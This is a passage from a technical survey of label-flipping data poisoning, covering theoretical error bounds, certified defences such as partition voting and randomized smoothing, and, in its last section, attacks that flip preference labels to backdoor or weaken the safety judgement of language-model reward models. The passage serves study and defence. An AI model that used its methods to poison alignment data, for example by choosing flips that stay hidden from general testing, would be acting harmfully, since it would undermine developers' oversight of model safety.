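Collecting more unlabelled photographs of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same photographs. Unlabelled data can help against a stronger attacker who changes inputs as well as labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) considers such an attacker, who picks the share η of examples to corrupt. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is then 1.5η, or η if the learner also has a trusted sample of unlabelled inputs. In a label-only attack the inputs are already clean, so the defender already has such a sample.

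A record of who supplied each label can also help decide between A and B. Suppose one account supplied all 30 B labels and ten different accounts supplied the ten A labels. Counting each account once gives ten votes to one for A. This works only if the number of accounts the attacker controls is limited, and it doesn't help when one company labelled the whole dataset. If the attacker flipped all 40 labels, none of the group's labels come from honest accounts. The defender would have to ask some honest accounts to label the group, or predict their answers from their other labels, as Dawson and Polikar's procedure does.

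### A limit on the average damage

Flips cannot do unlimited damage to overall accuracy. Let r be the share of labels that the attacker flips. For any model f, write E(f) for the share of training examples on which f disagrees with the true label, and Ẽ(f) for the share on which it disagrees with the recorded label. The two can differ only on flipped examples, so

|Ẽ(f) − E(f)| ≤ r

Now let f̃ be the model that best fits the recorded labels and f* the model that best fits the true ones. Then

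E(f̃) ≤ Ẽ(f̃) + r ≤ Ẽ(f*) + r ≤ E(f*) + 2r

The first and last steps use the inequality above. The middle step holds because no model fits the recorded labels better than f̃. Fitting the flipped labels therefore raises clean training error by at most 2r, for any number of classes and any choice of flips.

In the toy dataset, r is 3% and a perfect model exists, so the bound is 6%. The model that assigns label B to the whole group has a clean training error of 4%, so it satisfies the bound even though it misclassifies every member of the group.

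The factor of two cannot be improved for ordinary models. Diochnos shows this with rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no features are "yes". Inputs with the same count form a layer, and a rule must give the whole layer one label. As with the group of 40, an attacker who flips just over half the labels in enough layers can force an error of ε with a budget only slightly above ε/2.

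Models that make random predictions can do better on average. Suppose the attacker flips 20 of the group's 40 labels. A model that predicts one class for the whole group is wrong on all 40 images under one of the two explanations, while a model that chooses between the classes with equal probability for each image is wrong on about 20 under either. Blanc proved that a suitable randomised learner can lower the general limit from 2r to r, plus a term that shrinks with more data. This halves the worst-case average error, but accuracy on the group is still no better than chance.

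The 2r bound also has conditions that ordinary network training doesn't meet. It applies to zero-one loss, whereas a single flip can change cross-entropy by any amount. It assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, which can be computationally very hard. It covers only the training examples. A network that memorises all 1,000 recorded labels has a clean training error of exactly 3%, but this is little evidence of how well it will classify new photographs of the pickup. The bound extends to new data only if the training set is large relative to the model's flexibility.

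### Small groups and triggered inputs

If a group makes up a share s of the data, an overall error of 2r allows an error rate of up to 2r/s inside the group. For the group of 40, this is 6%/4%, or 150%, so the bound places no limit on the group's error. The bound rules out complete failure only for groups that make up more than 2r of the data, and it guarantees an error rate below 50% only for groups that make up more than 4r. With a 3% budget, 4r is 12% of the data, which is more than a whole class of CIFAR-10 (10%).

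The clean data contains no triggered images, so a model can misclassify all of them without raising its average error on clean data. With a 2% budget, the bound allows accuracy to fall by four percentage points. FLIP lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points at that budget, and its trigger worked 99.4% of the time.

Theorists have also studied attackers who want the model to get a specific input wrong. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that if some model in the class is perfect on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η. η is the attacker's budget, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs its models can label in every possible way.

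Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, explain the role of d with a set of coins. Suppose the data have d groups of equal size, and the label of one group gives no clue to the label of another. An attacker who knows which group matters can use the whole budget η there and change a share dη of its labels. With 25 groups of 40 examples and a budget of 3%, that share is 25 × 3% = 75%, as in the toy attack. The budget is only enough to capture one group, so the average error stays at 4%. But the attacker can choose any of the 25 groups, so every test input is at risk from an attacker who targets it in advance.

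Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the extra error rises to about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, when even the best rule makes some mistakes. If dη is 1%, its square root is 10%. Only a randomised learner can reach this rate. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can make a deterministic learner's error at least twice the best rule's. The attackers in both papers may replace whole examples, although changing the results of coin tosses requires only label flips.

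These formulas give very weak worst-case guarantees for neural networks. At a 3% budget, dη passes 1 once d reaches 34, and networks can fit random labels on tens of thousands of images, which suggests their d is far larger. A particular network may still do well on a particular dataset.

### Guarantees under different kinds of noise

The easiest case is random classification noise, which is symmetric noise with two classes and a rate η below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that the rule with the fewest disagreements with the recorded labels can then reach any target error ε, whatever the distribution of the inputs. As in the symmetric-loss theorem, the noise shrinks the differences between rules without changing their order. With N candidate rules and an acceptable failure probability δ, this many examples are enough:

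m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²)

For a million rules, with ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 16,000 examples at 3% noise and 350,000 at 40%.

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels can take far too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-complete even for rules that only list features that must all be present. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, researchers have had a polynomial-time algorithm since 1996, according to *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025). The running time of such an algorithm grows manageably with the size of the problem.

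Angluin and Laird also gave an early example of the problem that the group of 40 illustrates. In their example, two inputs are both positive. One makes up 10% of the data and has its label flipped 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and has its label flipped 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the recorded labels, but a rule that gets only the rare input wrong disagrees with 47.2%.

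An attacker who controls a randomly chosen share η of the labels, and decides which of those to flip, makes learning no harder than random noise does. Sloan proved that the number of examples that is enough under random noise is still enough here, and Diochnos sets out the argument. Random noise flips all of those labels, so the attacker can only change the outcome by leaving some of them correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement between the data and the true rule, and at most one between the data and any rival rule, so the true rule still has the fewest disagreements.

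This is a good theoretical reason for labelling platforms to assign items at random. If the attacker were randomly assigned 3% of the labels in the toy dataset, the probability of getting the 21 needed for a majority in the group would be below one in 10²¹.

Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can depend on the instance but never exceeds a limit η below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) describes this as equivalent to an attacker who controls a random share of the labels, so Sloan's result applies and any target error is possible in principle, but reaching it is difficult to do efficiently. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that, until shortly before its publication, nobody knew an efficient way to reach even 49% error when learning linear classifiers with a noise limit of 1%.

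Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs and disagrees with at most η + ε of the recorded labels. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time method can do better in general. The guarantee is weak if even one small group is very noisy, because η must be at least as high as the flip rate in that group. A group with a flip rate of 19 in 40 still counts as Massart noise, but it raises η to 47.5%, so the guarantee allows an error of 47.5% over the whole dataset. At 20 or more flips in 40, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the flip rate is at least 50%.

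Better results need more information. For linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin, *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) reports only one known kind of efficient method that comes within ε of the best error when the inputs are not Gaussian. Those methods use comparisons between pairs of inputs, which labels alone cannot provide. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) analyses an algorithm that can reject a dataset instead of returning a classifier. But the algorithm's success is measured by error on the recorded labels, so an attacker flipping every label in a group would not be a reason for it to reject the dataset.

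Deliberate flips fit the adversarial label noise model, in which an attacker may flip any set of labels up to a share η. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns a linear classifier with error at most a constant multiple of η. The algorithm requires inputs from an isotropic log-concave distribution, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. They proved a similar result for malicious noise. Without an assumption about the inputs, even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally hard, as *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) notes. Getting close to the best possible error remains hard even with Gaussian inputs, according to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces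 Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026).

The table compares the models at η = 3%. For Massart noise, 3% is the highest flip rate at any input.

| Noise model | Who picks the affected examples | Lowest error a deterministic model can guarantee | Polynomial-time result for linear classifiers | Assumption about inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Any target, with enough data | Any target | None |
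| Massart | Chance, at varying rates | Any target, with enough data | 3% + ε, on recorded labels | None |
| Malicious (inputs can change too) | Chance | 3.1% | A constant multiple of 3% | Isotropic log-concave |
| Adversarial label noise | The attacker | 6% | A constant multiple of 3% | Isotropic log-concave |

Blanc's results imply that random predictions would halve the 3.1% and the 6%. The assumption in the last column is a serious limitation for image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal description of how photographs are distributed. A defender therefore has no good reason to think that a collection of truck and automobile images satisfies the assumption.

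## Which defences are built for chosen flips, and what do they guarantee?

Some defences built for chosen flips, such as Robust DivideMix, are supported only by experiments. Others come with a certificate, a proof that no choice of up to r label flips could change the model's prediction for a given input. On CIFAR-10, r is typically a few hundred, fewer than the 1,000 to 1,500 flips the FLIP attack needs to work reliably.

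### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed checking each training example against its k nearest neighbours. If the most common label among the neighbours has a share of at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label. They reasoned that an attacker gains most by flipping examples far from the class boundary, where a wrong label is surrounded by correct ones.

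They tested the rule against their own greedy attack, which picks one flip at a time. At each step, the attack tries every remaining flip, retraining the classifier each time, and keeps the one that most harms the classifier's performance on separate data. Choosing 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is feasible for a linear classifier but not for a large network.

The experiments used linear classifiers, each trained on 100 breast-cancer records, 100 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, or 100 emails. Flipping 20 labels multiplied the test error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the cancer and email data, and slightly above it on the digits. With no attack, relabelling raised the error a little because it changed some correct labels.

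The greedy attack was fairly easy to defend against. It adds one flip at a time, so it is unlikely to build a cluster that has no effect until the 21st flip. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated flips to future research. In the toy dataset, each of the ten correctly labelled members of the attacked group has 39 neighbours inside the group, and 30 of those (77%) are labelled B. With k = 39 and η = 0.5, the rule therefore changes all ten correct labels to B, leaving the whole group mislabelled. With η = 0.8, it changes no labels.

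A larger k could correct the group's labels. If the next-nearest neighbours are all correctly labelled A examples, A labels are in the majority once k reaches 61, and the rule restores all 40. Paudice and colleagues also found that larger values of k worked better when many labels were flipped. But this setting would also relabel a genuine group of 30 B examples surrounded by A examples, and the attacker can respond by flipping a larger group. The defender also needs a way to choose k. Paudice and colleagues used 100 trusted examples, and about four of these would come from a group making up 4% of the data.

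Dey and Islam's neighbour check is closely related, but it deletes examples instead of relabelling them. Even on frozen features, the dog-to-cat backdoor still worked more than half the time after the check.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, introduced FLORAL, which flips labels on purpose during training so that the model learns to depend less on any few of them. It uses a kernel support vector machine, which predicts the sign of

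Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, k(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new input is to training example i, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights λᵢ, which lie between 0 and a limit C. Examples with large weights influence the boundary most.

In each round, a simulated attacker picks out the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half of them. The model then takes one gradient step on the altered labels, and a correction keeps the weights within their permitted range. Bal and colleagues target large weights instead of large losses because support vector machines already tolerate extreme outliers fairly well.

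This attacker is a slightly odd one to train against, because in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, flipping the examples nearest the boundary did less harm than flipping at random. However, a support vector machine also gives the maximum weight to examples on the wrong side of its boundary, and many wrongly labelled examples are there. With two classes, flipping a wrong label again corrects it. This probably helps explain why FLORAL repaired 25 to 35% of the labels that were wrong at the start.

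The main experiments used the IMDB film reviews and a synthetic two-dimensional dataset called Moon. The support vector machine classified the reviews using features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

| Dataset and labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain support vector machine | Nearest-neighbour relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, none | 96.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% |
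| Moon, 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| Moon, 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Moon, 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| IMDB, none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB, 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| IMDB, 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| IMDB, 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% |

FLORAL helps a good deal on Moon but hardly at all on the reviews. On the reviews, RoBERTa trained directly on the flipped labels fell to 77.2% at the 40% rate. FLORAL has a large lead over it, but a plain support vector machine on RoBERTa's features gets nearly all of that gain. Relabelling lost almost nine points on clean Moon data and 15 points on the most heavily attacked reviews, even though Bal and colleagues had matched its threshold to the flip rate.

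FLORAL barely reduces clean accuracy, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the dataset because the training step uses the similarity between every pair of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion numbers. Bal and colleagues speed up the correction step, but training still uses the pairwise similarities.

Bal and colleagues also prove that FLORAL's training converges to an equilibrium between the model and the simulated attacker if it starts close enough to one. This result is about the training algorithm and does not limit what a real attacker can achieve. FLORAL also did well against ALFA and the greedy attack, but they did not design it for backdoors and warn that it may be less effective against other attacks.

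### Averaging over random flips

A certificate of r = 44 means that retraining after changing any set of up to 44 labels would give the same prediction for that input. The defender has only the recorded labels, but if the attacker flipped at most 44 of them, training on the correct labels would have given the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r.

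Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, produced the first certificates of this kind for poisoned training data. Their idea is to drown the attacker's flips in random ones. Imagine flipping each label with probability q, training a model, noting its prediction and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote. If an attacker changes r labels beforehand, the random datasets are still much like those the original labels would have produced, so a lopsided vote cannot reverse. With two classes and a winning share p, the guarantee holds for

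r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))]

A vote of 99% to 1% certifies 19 flips with q = 0.4 but none with q = 0.1. More noise hides more of the attacker's flips, but it also makes the individual models less accurate and the vote closer.

Certifying many flips requires a very lopsided vote. At q = 0.12, certifying 100 flips requires a losing share below about 10⁻¹³², which is far too small to establish through repeated training runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a least-squares linear classifier on fixed features. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels, so a standard inequality can bound the losing share without any random training. The extra work per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training labels, but on most datasets they saw no noticeable slowdown compared with a neural network.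 A tighter bound would certify about twice as many flips from the same vote, but it can take a lot of computation to prepare in advance.

On CIFAR-10, with features learned from the images alone, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. It stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, for up to 427 flips.

Another test used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. A simple attack could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions, each with at most 23 flips. For 81.3% of test images, the smoothed classifier's prediction was correct and guaranteed not to change under up to 23 flips. Smoothing can reduce accuracy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier scored 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

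### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get larger certificates with a simpler method. They sort the training images by pixel values and assign them in turn to k parts. A separate model trains on the labels in each part, and the models vote. Because the sorting ignores labels, a flip cannot move an image to another part, so it affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

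Suppose 150 of 250 models vote for "truck", 60 for "automobile" and 40 for other classes. Each flip changes at most one vote, which narrows the gap by at most two, so after any 44 flips "truck" still leads, by 106 to 104 at worst. A 45th flip could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might resolve as "automobile". The prediction is therefore certified against 44 flips, or 0.09% of 50,000 labels.

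Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than k/2 flips. Using more models raises this limit but leaves each with fewer labels to train on. Levine and Feizi partly compensate by first learning features from all the images without their labels, which is safe when the attacker can only flip labels. On CIFAR-10, each model is then a linear classifier on those features. The training times below are totals on one graphics processor and exclude the time to learn the features.

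| Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips certified for half the test images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 47 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

Increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 lowers accuracy by less than two points and multiplies the median certificate by almost 16. With 50 or 250 models, the median is close to the maximum possible, so the models must have agreed almost unanimously on at least half the images. Much of the accuracy comes from features learned from the whole image collection. A version that also protects against altered images cannot learn from the whole collection, and it was only 44.5% accurate with 1,000 models.

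The certificate can be far larger when the task is unusually easy. When distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any such method can tolerate. If accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If 50 clean examples are enough, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned ones. The paper proves the conjecture in several cases. It also shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner available. The same holds for Finite Aggregation, a later method from *Improved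 Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) that improves the certificates by training the models on overlapping subsets.

The same limit applies to the group of 40, which 20 flips can make ambiguous. A model that can classify the group as trucks using the other 460 examples avoids this problem. Better features therefore raise the number of flips a defender can hope to certify, because each model needs fewer labels.

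### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

Certificates from smoothing and partition voting can greatly underestimate robustness. For example, a prediction certified against 44 flips might survive 400. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) compute the exact robustness for small datasets by solving the attacker's nested optimization problem.

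The method has three steps:

1. Replace the network with a support vector machine. As a network's layers become wider, training it with a particular loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine. The machine measures similarity with the "neural tangent kernel", which compares how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights.
2. Replace the training with equations. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a known set of conditions identifies its solutions exactly. Adding these conditions as constraints merges the attacker's problem and the victim's into one.
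3. Remove the products. The constraints multiply unknown labels by unknown weights. Because each label can only be +1 or −1, extra variables can express every product through linear constraints.

Standard optimization software can then search for the worst labelling within the flip budget. If even that labelling leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is safe. Otherwise the software returns flips that change it.

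The time required can grow exponentially with the number of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the 2026 paper that proved the sorting attack optimal, puts the practical limit at a few hundred training examples. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items and often learn from very few labels. Most of their datasets had ten labelled items per class.

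On a two-class version of Cora-ML, a graph of linked research papers, a 5% budget allows one flipped label. The best graph network classified 79.1% of the test items correctly with a certificate against any single flip. The figure was 52.8% for another popular design and 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignores the links. The ranking of the designs varied across datasets. Using the links helped against small budgets, but adding layers to networks with skip connections did not help and sometimes reduced robustness.

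These figures, like the certificates from smoothing and voting, allow the attacker a different set of flips for each test item. In practice, the victim usually trains once, so the attacker has to pick one set. Sabanayagam and colleagues also compute a "collective" certificate, which gives the largest number of test predictions that any single set of flips can change.

With four flips on Cora-ML, none of the graph networks compared had any prediction that was safe individually, but in every network more than 40% of predictions survived any single set of flips. This collective share levels off as flips are added. For two of the networks, a second flip lowered it by about 26 percentage points, while a fifth lowered it by 0.8. Nobody has explained this plateau.

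A collective certificate would suit FLIP, since FLIP uses one set of flips for all triggered images. But these calculations involve 20 labels, not 50,000.

### Exact certificates at the size of CIFAR-10

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) brings exact certification to CIFAR-10 by using a model that is easier to analyse. It proves that a support vector machine with strong enough regularization gives every training example the same weight, whatever the labels. This holds when the regularization parameter C is no larger than 1 divided by the largest total similarity between any training example and the whole training set. The prediction is then a vote of the training labels, weighted by their similarity to the test input, so the sorting attack gives the exact number of flips needed to change it.

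On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, which is enough for FLIP to work. However, only the most secure predictions are certified against that many flips.

The paper also improves partition voting, which assumes that one flip can change any model's vote. Suppose that ten models vote eight to two between two classes and that a tie would go to the original winner. Four votes must change to alter the result, so the usual certificate is three flips. If each of the eight models needs at least 25 flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 100 and the certificate rises to 99. Finding the fewest flips that would change the result is a version of the knapsack problem, which the paper solves in polynomial time.

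With this improvement, ten models had a median certificate of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, while 1,000 models of the same type had 173. On MNIST, 12 models reached 356 flips and 1,200 models reached 82. Splitting the data very finely can therefore lose some of a good model's robustness. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote among models of its type.

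The improvement is not decisive. The 219 is well below Levine and Feizi's median of 392, and it counts only correctly classified images, while their median covers all test images. The method mainly reduces the number of models to train, but computing the certificates offsets some of that saving. This took about five seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 models and just under two minutes with 500. With ordinary partition voting, the defender only has to count votes.

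The equivalence between the network and a support vector machine is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the difference shrinks with width. A defender could avoid this approximation by using the support vector machine itself. The network certified on CIFAR-10 is also much simpler than the ResNet-32 that FLIP attacks. It has one hidden layer, no nonlinear activation and fixed features as its input.

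### Certified budgets against published attacks

The table lists the CIFAR-10 certificates alongside the number of flips that two label-only backdoors need. FLIP's figures are for trucks classified as deer. GCB, the attack by Xu and colleagues, finds its own trigger.

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | What happens at this budget |
|---|---|---|
| About 45 | 0.09% | GCB succeeds 98.5% of the time |
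| 175 | 0.35% | Median certificate from smoothing |
| 219 | 0.44% | Median certificate from the improved vote of ten models |
| 300 | 0.6% | FLIP succeeds 54.9% of the time |
| 392 | 0.78% | Median certificate from a vote of 1,000 models |
| 500 | 1% | FLIP succeeds 87.2% of the time; highest possible certificate from 1,000 models |
| 1,000 | 2% | FLIP succeeds 99.4% of the time; the heavily regularized model still certifies some predictions |

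For most images, the certificates cover far fewer flips than the 1,000 to 1,500 that FLIP usually makes. Ordinary partition voting would need at least 2,000 models with 25 labels each to certify 1,000 flips, and at least 3,000 models with about 17 labels each to certify 1,500. The votes would also have to be nearly unanimous. Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models on MNIST, a much easier dataset. The individual models were 57.7% accurate, and the median certificate was 645 flips.

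An attack that flips more labels than the certificate covers may still fail. FLIP's best results come from networks that learn their features from the flipped labels, whereas all of these CIFAR-10 certificates use features learned without labels. FLIP was much weaker when the victim trained only the final layer of a pretrained network. Running FLIP against a partition vote would show how much protection remains beyond the certified budget.

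Certificates can also cover images that contain a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partition voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data. The certificate applies to any input, so if a truck image with the trigger gets 150 votes for "truck" and 60 for "deer", no set of 44 label flips could change the result to "deer". The same reasoning applies to smoothing and exact certificates.

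But the published medians come from ordinary test images. A trigger alters the image and could make the vote closer even if every training label is correct. Even a model trained on clean labels classifies some triggered dogs as cats. Because the defender does not know the trigger, they cannot measure certified accuracy on triggered images in advance.

The defender can instead compute a certificate for each input as it arrives and send the prediction to a person if the certificate is smaller than the number of flips an attacker could plausibly have made. With a vote of 250 models, the median certificate for ordinary images is 124 flips, so the defender could accept many predictions automatically against GCB's 45 flips but would have to send every image for review against 1,500.

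## Do the same weaknesses appear in preference labels for language models?

The weaknesses found in image classifiers also appear in preference labels for language models. Instead of naming a class, a preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a human annotator judged better. Flipping the label swaps the preferred and rejected answers without changing their text. A few hundred chosen flips can make a model noticeably worse at judging safety. When one group tested a standard noise correction on chosen flips, the correction made the damage nearly four times as large.

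### How preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(annotators prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of two points means that 88% of annotators would prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers without changing too much.

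Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines an answer's score as

β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the starting model's probability, and β is a constant. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If p is the resulting probability of the recorded preference, the loss is −log p. Both methods are therefore two-class classification with cross-entropy, and a flipped preference is an ordinary wrong label.

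### Random and selected flips compared

An early label-only attack, *RLHFPoison* (2023), is designed to make a reward model favour long answers. It starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer and drops those where a clean reward model gives the two answers very different quality scores. It then flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. The flips therefore look like honest disagreements about answers of similar quality.

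Other early attacks need more access than that of an annotator who can only pick between two given answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a language model writes new answers that resemble the preferred ones but mention a chosen entity positively or negatively. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds whole comparisons to the dataset.

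Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared random label flips with selected ones on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. To select the flips, they trained a model on the clean labels, ranked the pairs by how strongly it favoured the preferred answer, and flipped those at the top. This resembles the "furthest first" rule for support vector machines, which flips the clearest cases.

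Their most striking results come from a backdoor attack, which is not a pure label attack because it also adds a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts after five epochs of training.

| Pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (about 212 pairs) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
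| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Attacking 0.5% of the pairs, chosen by selection, worked as well as attacking 4% without selection. The attack was much weaker without the trigger. On Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by the same ranking, did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which removes all the preference information because each label is then equally likely to be right or wrong. However, the selected flips required over 10,000 changes.

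An attack with a narrower goal needs far fewer flipped labels. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models built on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 pairs and no triggers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They found 32 features related to safety, such as one for content that promotes discrimination, and flipped the pairs in which these features most clearly favoured the preferred answer. For comparison, they flipped random pairs and the pairs with the largest gap in reward.

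The scores below come from RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Guessing would score about 50.

| Labels flipped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, largest reward gap | 89.9 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5%, safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
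| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

About 500 flips chosen by safety features lowered the safety score by eight or nine points but did not change the chat score. The same number of random flips had no measurable effect. The one-point rise for the smaller model is probably chance, and gives some idea of how much these scores vary. A developer who tested only general chat would miss the attack, much as one who tested only clean accuracy would miss a backdoor.

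These scores measure the reward model, and some of the damage may not carry over to the language model trained with it. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite earlier work on RLHF backdoors in which choosing pairs by reward gap did not make the attack more efficient.

### The fewest flips that steer a model

Theory gives a lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs when the model is a log-linear policy, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features and changes only the weights in training. If the model currently assigns probability p to the recorded preference, DPO's gradient pulls the weights toward that preference with strength 1 − p. After a flip, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength p. Since (1 − p) + p = 1, the flip changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, regardless of p.

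*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this fact to turn the attack into a search for pairs whose fixed shifts add up to a required total. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so a total shift of length s takes at least s/(2β) flips, or 50 when β = 0.1 and s = 10. The attack can need far more flips than this minimum, because the shifts may point in different directions and partly cancel.

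Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard in general, and the paper's tests were small. In one test with 50 preference pairs, flipping seven labels was known to produce the target policy, and both of the paper's algorithms found those seven. The resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an attack that already works and look for one that has the same effect with fewer flipped labels. When a reward model's features are fixed, the labels influence it only through a sum of the feature differences between the answers in each pair, weighted by the labels. Suppose there is one feature, and the two answers differ by 1 on it in two of the pairs and by 2 in a third. Flipping the third pair then has the same effect as flipping the other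 two. With thousands of pairs and far fewer features, there are many such substitutes, and a linear program can find the one that needs the fewest flips.

The proof treats each label as a probability, so the attack may require flipping a pair's label 40% of the time. An attacker with one label per pair has to round this to flipping or not flipping, so the result only approximates the original attack. The reduction in flips is largest when the dataset is much bigger than the number of features, as is usual in practice.

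### The noise-corrected loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the backward correction for classifiers to preference data. They assume that each pair is flipped independently, with the same known probability ε below one half. Write L(A) for the DPO loss when the record prefers A, and L(B) for the loss when it prefers B. The corrected losses L̂ should equal the clean losses on average:

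(1 − ε) · L̂(A) + ε · L̂(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε) · L̂(B) + ε · L̂(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L̂(B). What remains is
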